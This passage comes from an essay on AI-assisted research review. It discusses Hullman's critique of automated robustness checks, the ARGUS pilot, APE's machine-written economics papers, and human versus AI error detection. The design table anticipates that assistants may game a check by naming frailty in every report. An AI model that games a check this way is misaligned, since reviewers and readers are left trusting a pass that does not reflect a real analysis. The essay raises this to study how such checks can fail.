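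Hullman argues that the analyses in a multiverse are not a random sample from any defined population, so the share that support a claim is not the probability that it is true. She adds that a false result can replicate reliably if every study shares the same measurement error, and that preregistration shows an analysis was planned in advance, but one adapted to the data can also be good if it accounts for the adaptation. She cites Bertran and colleagues, whose AI auditor screened agents' transcripts, among researchers who treat robustness as a core criterion for trustworthy conclusions. The hospital's analyses could meet that criterion even if they all left out frailty.

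She also expects that if reviewers reward what software can detect, authors will put more effort into that and less into things such as choosing the right estimand. In her view, leaving the final decision to a human doesn't solve this, because people rely too heavily on the software's flags.

The makers of these tools don't intend them as filters, which partly answers the objection. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes agents that reassessed ten published studies for a median of $56 each. It cautions against treating the findings as "automated verdicts", because agents make mistakes and a sensitive result is not necessarily a flawed one. Zhang and colleagues likewise leave the judgement to an expert. Hullman answers that these intentions don't control how a busy editor uses a red flag. The ARGUS pilot supports her, since an editor who rejected papers for high ratings would have acted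 on 24 ratings, among which the human raters saw at most two serious problems.

A stronger reply is that many studies would get no check at all without automated ones. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen 2026) quotes an *Economist* article on APE, the project that produces economics papers automatically. An AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 APE papers. Separately, AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers that leading journals had accepted and found a grave error in one in ten. The article warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the first verifier may be too strict, as ARGUS was. Even so, human reviewers could not read papers closely at the rate APE produces them. Hullman accepts that the surge in submissions may make some AI review necessary.

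Her remedy is to make developers write down how a signal should inform a decision, and how it could fail. For a check on the hospital's report, that might look like this:

| Component | A check that the report names its main missing confounder |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer wants to know | Whether the estimate reflects the drug or differences between patients |
| Signal | The report names a confounder and gives the imbalance that would remove the effect |
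| Use | Return reports that lack this, without ranking the others |
| Assumption behind the check | An assistant that can do this has considered how doctors chose patients |
| How it fails | The report names a plausible confounder and misses the real one |
| How readers may misread it | They take a pass to mean that confounding is small |
| How assistants may adapt | They name frailty in every report |

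This use of the check is close to integrity filtering. A journal can reasonably refuse a causal estimate reported without its main assumption, just as it can refuse one reported without a sample size. Ranking the remaining reports by how convincing their assumptions look would be epistemic filtering, and the evidence from ARGUS gives no reason to think software is ready to do that.

### What remains for a human expert

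Experiments so far suggest that people still find problems that AI misses. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues compared teams that checked published studies with no AI, with AI assistance, or with AI in the lead. The human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the others, and the AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than the AI-led ones. These results date from January 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since. Cowen's excerpt also describes a newer experiment by Alexis Akira Toda on economic theory papers. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not yet reliably replace the "human judgment that locates the flaw in the first place".

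People have some advantages in checking identification assumptions that don't come from intelligence. The hospital's doctors know why they gave the drug to one patient and not another, and that information may not exist in any file. A more capable assistant would ask the doctors better questions, but it would still depend on their answers. People also have to decide what counts as a threat. ARGUS was tested only on flaws that its developers listed from published research, so the test did not cover new kinds of flaws.

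Human judgement needs checking too. The two raters in the ARGUS pilot used the same rubric but initially disagreed on 9 of the 54 assessments they both made. A doctor may remember the patients who did well on the drug, or may not want to admit that colleagues avoided treating the frailest. The hospital should therefore ask several doctors separately how they chose patients, before showing them the estimate. If their accounts differ, or they all say frailty played a part, someone should read the 400 patients' notes.
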